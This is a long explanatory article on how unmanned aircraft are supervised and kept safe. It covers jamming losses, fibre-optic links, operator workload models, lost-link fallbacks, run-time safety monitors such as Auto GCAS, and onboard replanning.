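The war in Ukraine has produced many figures on failed drones, but few isolate the effect of interference. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, claimed in an interview that electronic warfare neutralises more than half of Russia's aerial targets. *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*, which reports the interview, gives no counting method. Skoretskyi included jammed navigation as well as suppressed control and video links. His figure could therefore include a long-range drone that lost satellite navigation on a preset route and missed, even though no operator had been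 controlling it.

The figures for Ukraine's own drones mostly concern first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed. Watling and Reynolds's *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (2025), from the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute, estimates that 60 to 80 percent of them fail to reach their targets from all causes, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. A Russian counter-drone unit gave an older, higher figure, telling the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones in its area did not arrive, though the unit had an obvious interest in crediting its own work. The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, which relays the claim, adds that distance and terrain also blocked the radio link.

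None of these figures is a loss rate for interference alone, which could be much lower. If 70 percent of drones fail and interference causes half of those failures, it stops 35 percent of all drones. If it causes nine-tenths of the failures, it stops 63 percent.

It is just as hard to convert the percentages into numbers of drones. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, cites an estimate that one Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. For a brigade that uses 500, the British range would mean 300 to 400 failures a month. OSW expected Ukraine to build more than 4.5 million drones of all types in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones, while the Australian Army Research Centre puts FPV drones alone at 4.5 million. Because these production estimates differ so much, any national total for losses is a rough guess.

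Loss rates also go out of date quickly because both sides keep changing their equipment. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the analyst Thomas Withington told The Kyiv Independent for its autumn 2026 report. A loss rate from one stretch of the front in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about another stretch two years later.

### Control through a glass fibre

Both armies have responded to interference partly by replacing radio links with optical fibre. A fibre-optic drone unwinds thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and pulses of light carry orders out and video back along the same strand. Radio jamming does not affect this link, hills do not block it, and it gives off no radio signal for an enemy to detect. The pilot can keep a clear picture almost down to the ground, where a radio link often fails. Light covers 20 km of fibre in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the fibre adds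 negligible delay.

The fibre's weight limits its length. An ordinary coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs roughly 65 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.3 kg without the spool and its casing. On a small quadcopter, this leaves less capacity for batteries or cargo.

The spool also limits the total length of the drone's path rather than its distance from the pilot. A drone that flies straight out for 10 km on a 20 km spool has 10 km of fibre left. One circle with a radius of 1 km uses 6.3 km of that, so the drone cannot complete a second. If the pilot wants the drone back, the spool must also hold enough fibre for the return flight. Fibre therefore suits short, direct flights much better than watching a road for three hours.

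The drone also has to avoid doubling back or turning sharply among trees, because the fibre may catch on a branch or in the propellers. A radio link often weakens gradually and may return, but a broken fibre cuts the link at once and for the rest of the flight. Unless the drone carries a back-up radio, it then depends entirely on its onboard software.

A fibre-optic link does not reduce how much attention a drone needs from its pilot. The link's main attraction is a picture clear enough to steer by, so each drone usually occupies one pilot. Armed forces that want one person to direct many aircraft need software that can operate each aircraft for longer without that person's attention.

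### How many aircraft one person can supervise

*GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations, cites a DARPA baseline of at least one operator for each military unmanned aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded programmes meant to let one person supervise many aircraft.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, a number they call fan-out. In its common form it is

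N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back above that level. If an aircraft can go ten minutes without attention and then needs two minutes of it, each cycle lasts twelve minutes, so the operator can serve six such aircraft in turn. If both times are three minutes, the operator can serve only two.

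Those numbers assume that the operator works without a break and that the aircraft need her attention one after another. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, she can control about four aircraft instead of six.

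Surprises shorten neglect time because the aircraft's plan stops fitting the situation sooner. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, so it stops and waits sooner when its path has more obstacles. Surprises also lengthen interaction time, during which the operator has to choose which aircraft to help, understand its situation, work out a plan and turn the plan into commands. Most of that is quick when the task is familiar, but when a storm closes the planned route, the operator may have to study the map and ask a commander what matters most. With the same operator and aircraft, neglect time can therefore fall from ten minutes to three while interaction time rises from two minutes to three.

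A storm may also affect every aircraft at once. If each of the six needs three minutes of help, the last waits 15 minutes before the operator starts on it, even if the operator could handle the average workload.

Cummings and Mitchell include such delays by adding a waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, adding a three-minute wait lowers the estimate from six aircraft per operator to three. The wait may occur because the operator is attending to another aircraft or has not noticed that this one needs attention.

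In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and the other with thirteen. Once a participant selected an aircraft in trouble, finding and sending a solution took 81.5 seconds on average. Aircraft in a queue waited 35 seconds, but those whose problems nobody had noticed waited 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

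In the harder session, including the waits in the estimate cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the type of software help. Participants struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked the aircraft. Even the most automated version, which carried out certain actions unless the participant vetoed them within 30 seconds, showed a 36 percent drop. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact figures would not carry over to a real control station. Still, the unnoticed delays were large enough to give good reason to distrust estimates that leave them out.

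*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the common formulas overestimate how many aircraft one operator can supervise. Neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. If an aircraft could fly unattended for ten minutes but its operator leaves it for only four between two-minute checks, she can supervise three aircraft instead of six. Better software will not raise that number until she trusts the aircraft to fly alone for longer. But if she trusts an aircraft too much, it may need help long before she checks it.

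### A hundred robots and one missing dot

Some operators have supervised far more vehicles than these estimates might suggest. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander directing a mixed swarm of air and ground robots at US Army urban training sites, under a DARPA programme. According to Oregon State University, commanders selected a "play", a prepared group manoeuvre that they could adjust slightly, instead of driving each vehicle. This shortens interaction time because one command directs many robots.

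The commander completed the missions, but his estimated workload, based partly on body-worn sensors, frequently crossed the overload threshold. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams said this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 km in a minute, so even a short overload could matter if it coincided with the one event that needed a human decision. The completed missions show that the commander could recover from overload, but he may still have missed things he should have noticed.

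A later experiment found much less strain. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, as they supervised simulated fleets for an hour at a time. The busiest condition, which had data from six pilots, had a target of 80 to 100 drones in the air. Crewed aircraft approached the area and the weather turned bad, yet workload generally stayed within the normal range and was not significantly different from workload with 25 to 30 drones. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones necessarily make a pilot perform worse.

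That conclusion is reasonable for Wing's drones but does not extend easily to a military mission. The drones could respond to many unexpected events without help, which makes neglect time very long. The disruptions were ones pilots meet in ordinary shifts, and the researchers told the pilots roughly when the weather report would change. Pilots were expected to respond to bad weather by pausing operations, which is a single decision for the whole fleet. A commander whose aircraft have found a missing bridge, a damaged relay and an unknown vehicle has to make three separate decisions.

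Simultaneous problems appear to increase workload. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched scenarios with several drones and rated their workload. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in the calmer scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 when several events coincided and at least one drone responded wrongly.

Too little work can also reduce awareness. Cummings and Mitchell warn that operators may become bored or complacent and miss a problem, even when they have plenty of time to deal with it. An operator who returns to a neglected aircraft has to recover situational awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this recovery separately, because recorded mouse clicks show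 when an operator selects an aircraft but not when she understands its situation.

Warnings that do not rely on sight may help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports that haptic cues, which people feel rather than see, improved awareness during rare hazards without adding workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and people who feel more aware do not always notice more. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), writing about power grids and similar infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also caution that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their responses.

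The number of aircraft may also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone disappeared, and asked what colour it had been. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but after a small reduction participants tended to report a higher workload than is normal for a swarm of that size, as if some of the earlier effort persisted. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. Watching coloured dots is much simpler than supervising a mission, but operators could face a similar increase when interference lifts and a dozen aircraft that had been out of contact start reporting at once.

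## Preset fallbacks and safety monitors

An unmanned aircraft needs a way to operate when its operator is out of contact or busy elsewhere. The oldest solution is a fallback, a behaviour that people set before flight and that the aircraft switches to when it detects a stated condition, such as silence on the command link. The software only has to detect the condition and carry out an action that engineers have already checked, without interpreting the wider situation.

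### From missed messages to landing

The most familiar fallback is the lost-link procedure. Details differ between aircraft, but a typical procedure runs as follows.

1. **Missed messages.** The control station sends a short signal at fixed intervals, say once a second, even when the operator has no orders to give. The aircraft records when the last valid one arrived.
2. **Timer.** If none arrives for a set time, say 30 seconds, the aircraft enters lost link. Until then it carries on with its task. Its transponder may now broadcast a code that warns air traffic controllers.
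3. **Attempts to reconnect.** The aircraft tries a back-up radio or a satellite. It may also climb, since going from 100 metres to 1,000 nearly triples its radio range over flat country.
4. **Holding pattern.** The aircraft flies to a point that planners chose for clear airspace and good reception, and circles there until a set time passes or its fuel falls to a set level.
5. **Return.** It flies home along a preset route at a preset height.
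6. **Landing or flight termination.** It lands itself if it can. If it cannot, some aircraft end the flight deliberately, by stopping the engine or opening a parachute over a place where few people are likely to be.

If the link comes back, the operator can take over at any stage. A careful design keeps the procedure running until the operator explicitly takes control, because otherwise two seconds of contact could cancel the return. Commanders set separate rules for any weapons on board.

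The main advantage of a preset fallback is that people can predict what the aircraft will do. An operator who knows when the last message arrived can work out when the aircraft will leave its holding pattern and which way it will come home, and can warn other aircraft. Software that chooses a new plan may serve the mission better, but the operator can no longer work out the aircraft's timing and route this way.

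### Setting the timer and the route

A timer that is too short makes the aircraft react to harmless gaps in the link. Suppose the link drops 40 times in a flight and the lengths of the gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5 seconds. The chance that a gap outlasts a timer of T seconds is then e^(−T/5). A 15-second timer would needlessly trigger the lost-link response about twice a flight, whereas a 30-second timer would do so on about one flight in ten. At 50 metres a second, the extra 15 seconds mean another 750 metres without direction, which matters little over open country but could matter a great deal beside a border.

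If the timer is too long, the aircraft can run out of fuel before it gets home. An aircraft that has fuel for 45 minutes and needs 40 to return will be five minutes short if it waits ten minutes first. Designers can prevent this by adding a fuel trigger that applies regardless of the timer. They can also set different delays for different actions, such as 30 seconds before the aircraft tries to reconnect and ten minutes before it goes home.

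Neither delay detects an intermittent link. Counting the messages that arrive works better. A link that is up for 2 seconds in every 10 delivers about a fifth of its messages, so a rule that triggers when fewer than 30 percent arrive in a minute would detect it.

A return route that was safe when planned can become unsafe during the flight. Suppose planners set a return height of 700 metres for an aircraft that will work east of a 900-metre ridge, with its base further east. Two hours later, the operator sends it west of the ridge to look at a road. If the link then fails, the aircraft flies straight towards its first return point and into the hillside. Helicopters that enter the return corridor after the aircraft takes off create a similar danger. The control station can reduce the risk, but only while the link works, by checking the return route from each new destination and blocking the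 order until the operator has corrected any conflict.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1,400 kg, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It was supposed to be flying a preprogrammed route near Patuxent River naval air station, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Contact failed about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reported, and the helicopter should then have returned to base. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said in a statement quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

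Instead the Fire Scout flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest into restricted airspace around the capital. It flew at 2,000 feet, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. Operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and then landed it at Webster Field, part of the naval air station. DefenceTalk says this took 20 minutes, while IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, says about 30. The helicopter stayed at least 40 miles from Washington, but according to DefenceTalk the air defence command was about to send F-16s to intercept it. An admiral said the choice was between shooting it down and letting it run out of fuel in the hope that it would come down in a field.

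The aircraft's fallback failed when it was needed, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly. The accident is therefore not an example of an outdated route or a badly set timer. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user combined with the software error.

A fallback is also software and can fail, so it needs its own check. If an aircraft that should be returning is several kilometres off its return route, a separate program could detect the failure without knowing its cause and order the aircraft to hold or land before it reaches a forbidden area.

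A fallback can also run as programmed and still be useless. In April 2006 a Predator B of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, and he moved to a second one where a lever was set to cut off fuel, so the engine stopped. The crew saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, so they shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure. Under that procedure the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and wait for contact, which it could not do with its engine stopped.

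Gorman and Payne use the term open-loop control for a system that follows a prescribed procedure from its starting conditions and cannot respond to disturbances. A lost-link procedure is only partly open-loop, since the autopilot still corrects for wind, but its steps run in a fixed order, and at Nogales no step checked that the engine was running.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

The lost-link procedure starts after the link has failed, but another kind of fallback has to act before the harm occurs, for example to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Such fallbacks usually follow the simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

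In normal flight, a complex controller, such as a neural network or an elaborate route planner, flies the aircraft. It has too many possible behaviours for engineers to test them all. A run-time monitor, a simple program that engineers have checked separately, compares the aircraft's state with a limit many times a second. When the aircraft gets too close to the limit, a switch passes control to a simple backup controller that performs a single manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing.

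The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the limit, because the backup needs room to work. Suppose an aircraft is sinking towards an altitude floor at speed v, detection and response take a time t, and the backup can then slow the descent at a rate a. The height it needs is

v × t + v²/(2a)

An aircraft descending at 20 metres a second, with a 0.6-second delay and an upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, needs 12 + 20 = 32 metres to stop its descent. At 40 metres a second it needs 104 metres, more than three times as much. If a weak backup can provide an upward acceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft needs 212 metres even at 20 metres a second, and the monitor has to interrupt descents that an aircraft with greater upward acceleration could safely have continued.

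Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If the switch does this as soon as the aircraft is clear of the limit, the controller may repeat the dive, and control will alternate between the two programs as the aircraft descends and climbs. A common remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

This design lets engineers use a controller that they cannot fully verify. They have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switch works, and that the backup can recover from every state in which it might receive control. If they succeed, no error by the complex controller can make the aircraft break the limit that the monitor enforces. The controller can still make errors that don't break this limit, such as flying the aircraft to the wrong village.

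### Saving F-16s from the ground

The best-tested example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16, a crewed fighter. It has much the same structure as the simplex design, with the human pilot in place of the complex controller. It is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

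The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and intervening earlier would interrupt safe manoeuvres. When that moment comes depends on how steep the dive is. At a steady 200 metres a second, a 5 g pull-up uses about 130 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and about 480 metres from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost during the roll and the reaction time. A fixed warning height would therefore be too high for the shallow dive or too low for the steep one.

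By the latest count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported these figures in December 2026 from a speech by Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announcing the system's installation on Israel's F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower and probably older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s.

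These figures come mostly from organisations that built the system, and each "save" depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The total does not measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real use, we can be 95 percent confident that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 pull-ups. Service use alone would have taken far longer to show this, because the system has made only roughly one save a year since 2014, even though more than 600 F-16s carried it by 2016. The US Navy apparently finds the record convincing, since it is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto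 GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The record is harder to apply to unmanned aircraft because they have no pilot aboard to help finish a recovery. Popular Science describes two fighter pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish the recovery. On an unmanned aircraft with no link, control returns to the software that was flying before. If a wrong map led that software into the dive, it may well dive again, so the designer needs a further fallback, such as leaving the area and holding.

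### A limit that tightens near the floor

A last-moment pull-up is abrupt. Where the mission software already commands the sink rate, engineers can instead use a barrier rule, which restricts the command more and more as the aircraft approaches a limit. For an altitude floor the rule is

permitted sink rate ≤ k × height above the floor

With k set at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 300 metres above the floor may descend at up to 30 metres per second. The limit falls to 5 metres per second at 50 metres and to zero at the floor. If the software commands a descent of 20 metres per second, the rule changes nothing above 200 metres but reduces the rate to 10 metres per second at 100 metres.

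An aircraft that descends as fast as the rule allows follows the curve

height above the floor = starting height × e^(−kt)

The aircraft descends from 300 metres to 50 in about 18 seconds, then slows steadily and never quite reaches the floor. The mission software keeps control throughout, whereas a simplex switch would have passed it to the backup.

The rule works only if the aircraft can follow the commanded sink rate. To stay within the limit while sinking at 30 metres a second, it needs an upward acceleration of 0.1 × 30 = 3 metres per second squared, which many aircraft can manage. With k at 0.5, the rule would permit a sink rate of 150 metres a second at the same height, and the aircraft would need 75 metres per second squared, which few could manage. Engineers therefore have to choose k to suit the aircraft. The aircraft also has to be within the limit when the rule takes effect. If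 it is already sinking at 30 metres a second at a height of 50 metres, it may hit the floor however quickly the software corrects the command.

### Bridging a short gap, aborting on a long one

*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (Sahu and Kumar, 2026) combines a barrier rule with a fallback for broken communication. The system consists of a ground rover that supervises the mission, a 14 kg six-rotor carrier aircraft and a 1.8 kg quadcopter. The quadcopter takes off from the carrier in mid-air, flies a short trip and lands back on the hovering carrier.

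To land, the quadcopter needs to know where the carrier is. The carrier sends its position and velocity by radio, with the time of each measurement. When a message is late or missing, the quadcopter's computer assumes that the carrier has kept moving at its last known velocity:

predicted position = last position + last velocity × age of the message

The error in this prediction is at most ½ × a × (age)², where a is the carrier's greatest acceleration and age is the time since the last message. If a is 2 metres per second squared, the error is at most 1 cm after a tenth of a second, 25 cm after half a second and 1 metre after one second. The quadcopter must be within 40 cm horizontally of the carrier's centre before it may land, so short gaps between messages do little harm. If the last message is older than a set limit, the software abandons the approach and sends the quadcopter to a safe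 holding position.

Sahu and Kumar tested lost messages only in simulation, with 3 percent of messages missing and an average delay of 0.08 seconds. Removing the prediction made the landing slower and less accurate, but they compared the two versions on only one simulated sequence of wind and lost messages, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Outdoors, in light wind, 17 of 20 attempts at the complete sequence succeeded. With so few trials, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 95 percent. The radio link worked throughout the campaign, and in the successful landings the newest message was between 71 and 131 milliseconds old. The flights are therefore good evidence that the aircraft can land on one another, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens during a long gap in communication. In one of the three failures, the quadcopter drifted sideways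 on release and caught in a rope. In another, the carrier bobbed too much to release it. In the third, the quadcopter broke off its approach for a reason the researchers could not determine.

Sahu and Kumar's barrier rule limits how fast the quadcopter closes the last vertical distance to its seated position. In each 0.05-second step, it may cover no more than 15 percent of the remaining distance. That allows about 1.2 metres a second at 40 cm and about 0.3 at 10 cm. The guarantee is weaker because the software controls acceleration rather than sink rate. A quadcopter that is already falling fast may need more thrust than its motors can produce, in which case the software aborts the landing. Sahu and Kumar claim safety only if the motors have enough thrust at every step and the prediction for the next step is exact. If each prediction can be wrong by 1 cm, the errors can add up and take the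 quadcopter almost 7 cm past the limit.

The link in this study runs between two aircraft, and the method is of limited use for the operator's command link. Software can predict where a hovering carrier will be in half a second because physics limits how quickly it can move, but no similar limit applies to what a commander might order next. An aircraft can safely assume for a few seconds that its last order still stands, though this is a judgement about the mission, with no formula for estimating the error.

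### Several monitors, one set of controls

Auto GCAS guards only against hitting the ground. An unmanned aircraft may need separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, the edge of its permitted airspace, low fuel and engine trouble, and their responses can conflict. Suppose an aircraft is 60 metres above a ridge and another aircraft is crossing 60 metres above it. The ground monitor commands a climb while the traffic monitor commands a descent. If the ground monitor always has priority, the aircraft climbs towards the other aircraft. A level turn might avoid both hazards, but neither monitor would command one because each responds to only one hazard.

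NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, which had earlier hosted flight tests of Auto GCAS, developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture to organise such monitors. Complex mission software flies the aircraft while several simple monitors each watch for one hazard and hold a prepared response to it. A central module compares the consequences of the hazards they report and chooses which response controls the aircraft, giving more weight to harm to people than to the loss of the aircraft. If the engine fails near a town, for instance, the module could let the aircraft leave its permitted airspace to reach an empty field. The architecture is "expandable" because developers can add monitors without redesigning the rest of the system.

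The central module solves part of the problem by letting priorities depend on the situation. But it can choose well only if at least one available response is good. It also has to be simple enough to check, which gets harder as monitors are added. Five monitors have 10 pairs of responses that could conflict, and ten monitors have 45. The architecture is a research design, so it has no record of saves in service to compare with the F-16 system's.

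### When the monitor has the wrong information

A safety monitor can respond wrongly if its data are wrong. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If interference shifts the aircraft's estimated position by a kilometre, the software compares the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain. It may then pull up over flat ground or fail to pull up before a ridge.

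A small altimeter error can also make the barrier rule permit too fast a descent. A pressure altimeter reads about 80 metres too high if the air pressure has fallen by 10 hectopascals since it was last set. An aircraft actually 50 metres above its floor then appears to be 130 metres above it, and the rule permits a sink rate of 13 metres a second instead of 5. A radar altimeter, which measures height directly, would reveal the error over level ground. Engineers can also raise the floor by the largest error they expect, though this keeps the aircraft higher on every flight, even when the altimeter is accurate.

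A monitor may also fail together with the system it monitors. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS crashed off eastern Taiwan. The air force later said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. For the same reason, a monitor on an unmanned aircraft protects best when it has its own processor, power supply and sensors. These add weight, and they may cost more than a cheap quadcopter is worth.

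### A safe aircraft and an abandoned mission

A fallback that works perfectly may still be the wrong response. Suppose an aircraft is assigned to watch a road for three hours, and interference breaks the link for 12 minutes after the first hour. If the aircraft is set to return home after five minutes without a link, it lands safely but completes little more than a third of its task. An aircraft that stayed, stored its pictures and sent them when the interference lifted could have delivered nearly everything. If ten aircraft in the area follow the same rule, all ten leave. The quadcopter that broke off its approach in Sahu and Kumar's trials made the same trade-off on a small scale: backing away reduced the risk to both aircraft but left the sequence unfinished.

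Planners can write fallbacks that fit the mission better, such as "finish this pass over the road, store the pictures, then return", but the number of cases grows quickly. Five mission phases, a working or broken link, a working or broken camera and three fuel levels make 60 combinations. Adding three grades of wind makes 180, and somebody has to choose and test an action for each. Planners usually group the cases and choose the cautious action for most of them, which is why so many procedures end with the aircraft returning home. Even the full list of 180 would not cover a bridge carried away by a flood. The aircraft would have to make a new plan on board to look for the ford upstream.

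## Changing the plan in flight

Replanning means that the aircraft computes a new route, task order or goal on board when the original plan no longer fits the situation. Unlike a preset fallback, a new plan can suit conditions that nobody listed before take-off, such as lorries using a ford because the bridge is gone.

### From an unexpected picture to a new plan

To detect when it needs to replan, the software stores what the aircraft should observe at the end of each step of the plan, such as "bridge in view" or "58 minutes of fuel left", and compares this with what the sensors report.

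Small differences from the forecast are normal, so the software needs a tolerance. Suppose changes in the wind make the fuel reading differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A tolerance of 2 minutes would raise about six false alarms in a flight of 20 legs. A tolerance of 6 minutes would raise only about one in 19 flights, but a slow leak could go unnoticed for longer. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a planner that allows for such differences by storing a range of acceptable values for each action.

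A genuine mismatch may also be harmless. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues try to build software that can tell harmless mismatches from those that matter. If the aircraft finds the bridge half hidden by scaffolding, for example, it can still photograph the lorries that cross.

When the mismatch matters, the software looks for a cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. If the picture doesn't show an expected bridge, the aircraft may be in the wrong place, the camera may be faulty, or the bridge may be gone. The software can test the first explanation by comparing the river's bends with its stored map.

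*An ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2014) applies this kind of reasoning to lost radio contact between aircraft. The software searches for events it could not have observed that would explain the silence, such as a broken radio or an aircraft abandoning its mission. It ranks simpler explanations first, so an aircraft stopping where it was ranks above one flying off unpredictably. This ranking makes the explanations easier to act on, but it can mislead when two things have failed at once.

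The explanation determines how much of the plan has to change. The software computes options and discards any that break a fixed limit, such as the fuel needed to get home or the edge of the permitted airspace. It ranks the rest and passes the best to the guidance software. Run-time monitors continue to check the chosen plan, and the comparison starts again with new expectations.

The aircraft keeps moving while the software computes a new route. At 50 metres a second it covers 1 km in a 20-second computation, so a route that starts from its old position is out of date before it is finished. The software can instead plan from the point the aircraft will reach in 20 seconds, or make the aircraft circle until the route is ready.

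### A new route, a new task order or a new goal

Route repair changes the path but keeps the tasks and goals. The usual method is graph search, which treats the map as a network of points joined by flyable legs. A common version, called A* ("A star"), ranks each point by

distance flown to reach it + straight-line distance from it to the destination

Suppose a newly closed area blocks the direct path to the ford. A point west of the area is 6 km away and 8 km in a straight line from the ford, for an estimated total of 14 km. A point to the east is 9 km away and 4 km from the ford, for an estimated total of 13 km, so the software explores the eastern route first. If a ridge lengthens the rest of that route to 7 km, the total rises to 16 km and the software turns to the western route. Because a straight line never overestimates the remaining distance, the search can stop at the first complete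 route that is no longer than any estimate still on its list. That route is the shortest in the network.

Task replanning changes what the aircraft does and in what order. Six bridges can be photographed in 720 orders, and twelve in about 479 million. A constraint planner does not have to try every order. If starting at the northernmost of twelve bridges would make the aircraft miss a deadline at the southernmost, the planner rejects in one step all of the roughly 40 million orders that start there.

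Another approach, hierarchical task network planning, breaks a large task into smaller ones until only actions that can be carried out directly remain. It does this with methods, which are recipes that people write in advance, each with conditions for its use. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) gives the example of a rescue boat searching the coast of an island. One method covers the whole coast, and another covers only the part that the boat has not yet searched. The planner can combine methods into plans that nobody wrote out, but it could search for a ford only if somebody had supplied a method for finding another crossing.

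Goal reasoning changes what the aircraft is trying to achieve. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux and colleagues, 2010) introduced a widely used form of it, goal-driven autonomy, in which the software detects a mismatch, explains it, forms a new goal in response, and decides which pending goals to pursue. Aha argues that this is useful only when the operator is not always available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation beforehand. If people could list those goals, the software would only have to look up the right one, as it does with a preset fallback.

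Aha's group tested the method on a 19 kg underwater vehicle, which has a similar communication problem because water can cut it off from its operators for long periods. The vehicle was surveying an area and carried on when it detected the engine noise of an unexpected surface vessel. When it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, retreated to a safe point and circled there until the pings stopped, then resumed the survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six sea trials, although the surface vessel was simulated in both. Six successes in six trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 60 percent. The designers had also specified that pings should lead to a retreat, so the trials show that the vehicle could suspend and resume a goal, but not that it could create a new one.

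A harder simulated test involved uncrewed aircraft in air combat, where the software had to respond to failed predictions, low fuel and new opportunities. The full version won 127 of 200 engagements against a version with simpler components, and lost 50. The two versions differed in several ways, so the result does not show how much changing goals helped.

Rizzo and colleagues isolated the effect of forming new goals by comparing two simulated rescue boats. Waves could wash survivors off either boat, but only one boat could form the goal of going back to look for them. With unlimited time, that boat saved many more people whenever waves covered at least a tenth of the map. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two boats saved almost the same proportion of people, and the boat that could form the new goal had a small advantage only in the roughest conditions. Pursuing a new goal takes time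 and fuel, so an aircraft near the end of its endurance may gain little from one.

Software that changes goals too readily can waste a flight switching between them. Rizzo and colleagues limit this switching by letting the software choose a goal only when it has finished the current one or has just formed a new one. The software sets the interrupted goal aside and can return to it later. If it finds no workable plan, it stays idle until conditions change. A boat can wait, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and burn fuel, so it needs a preset fallback for when planning fails.

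### Acting on an uncertain picture

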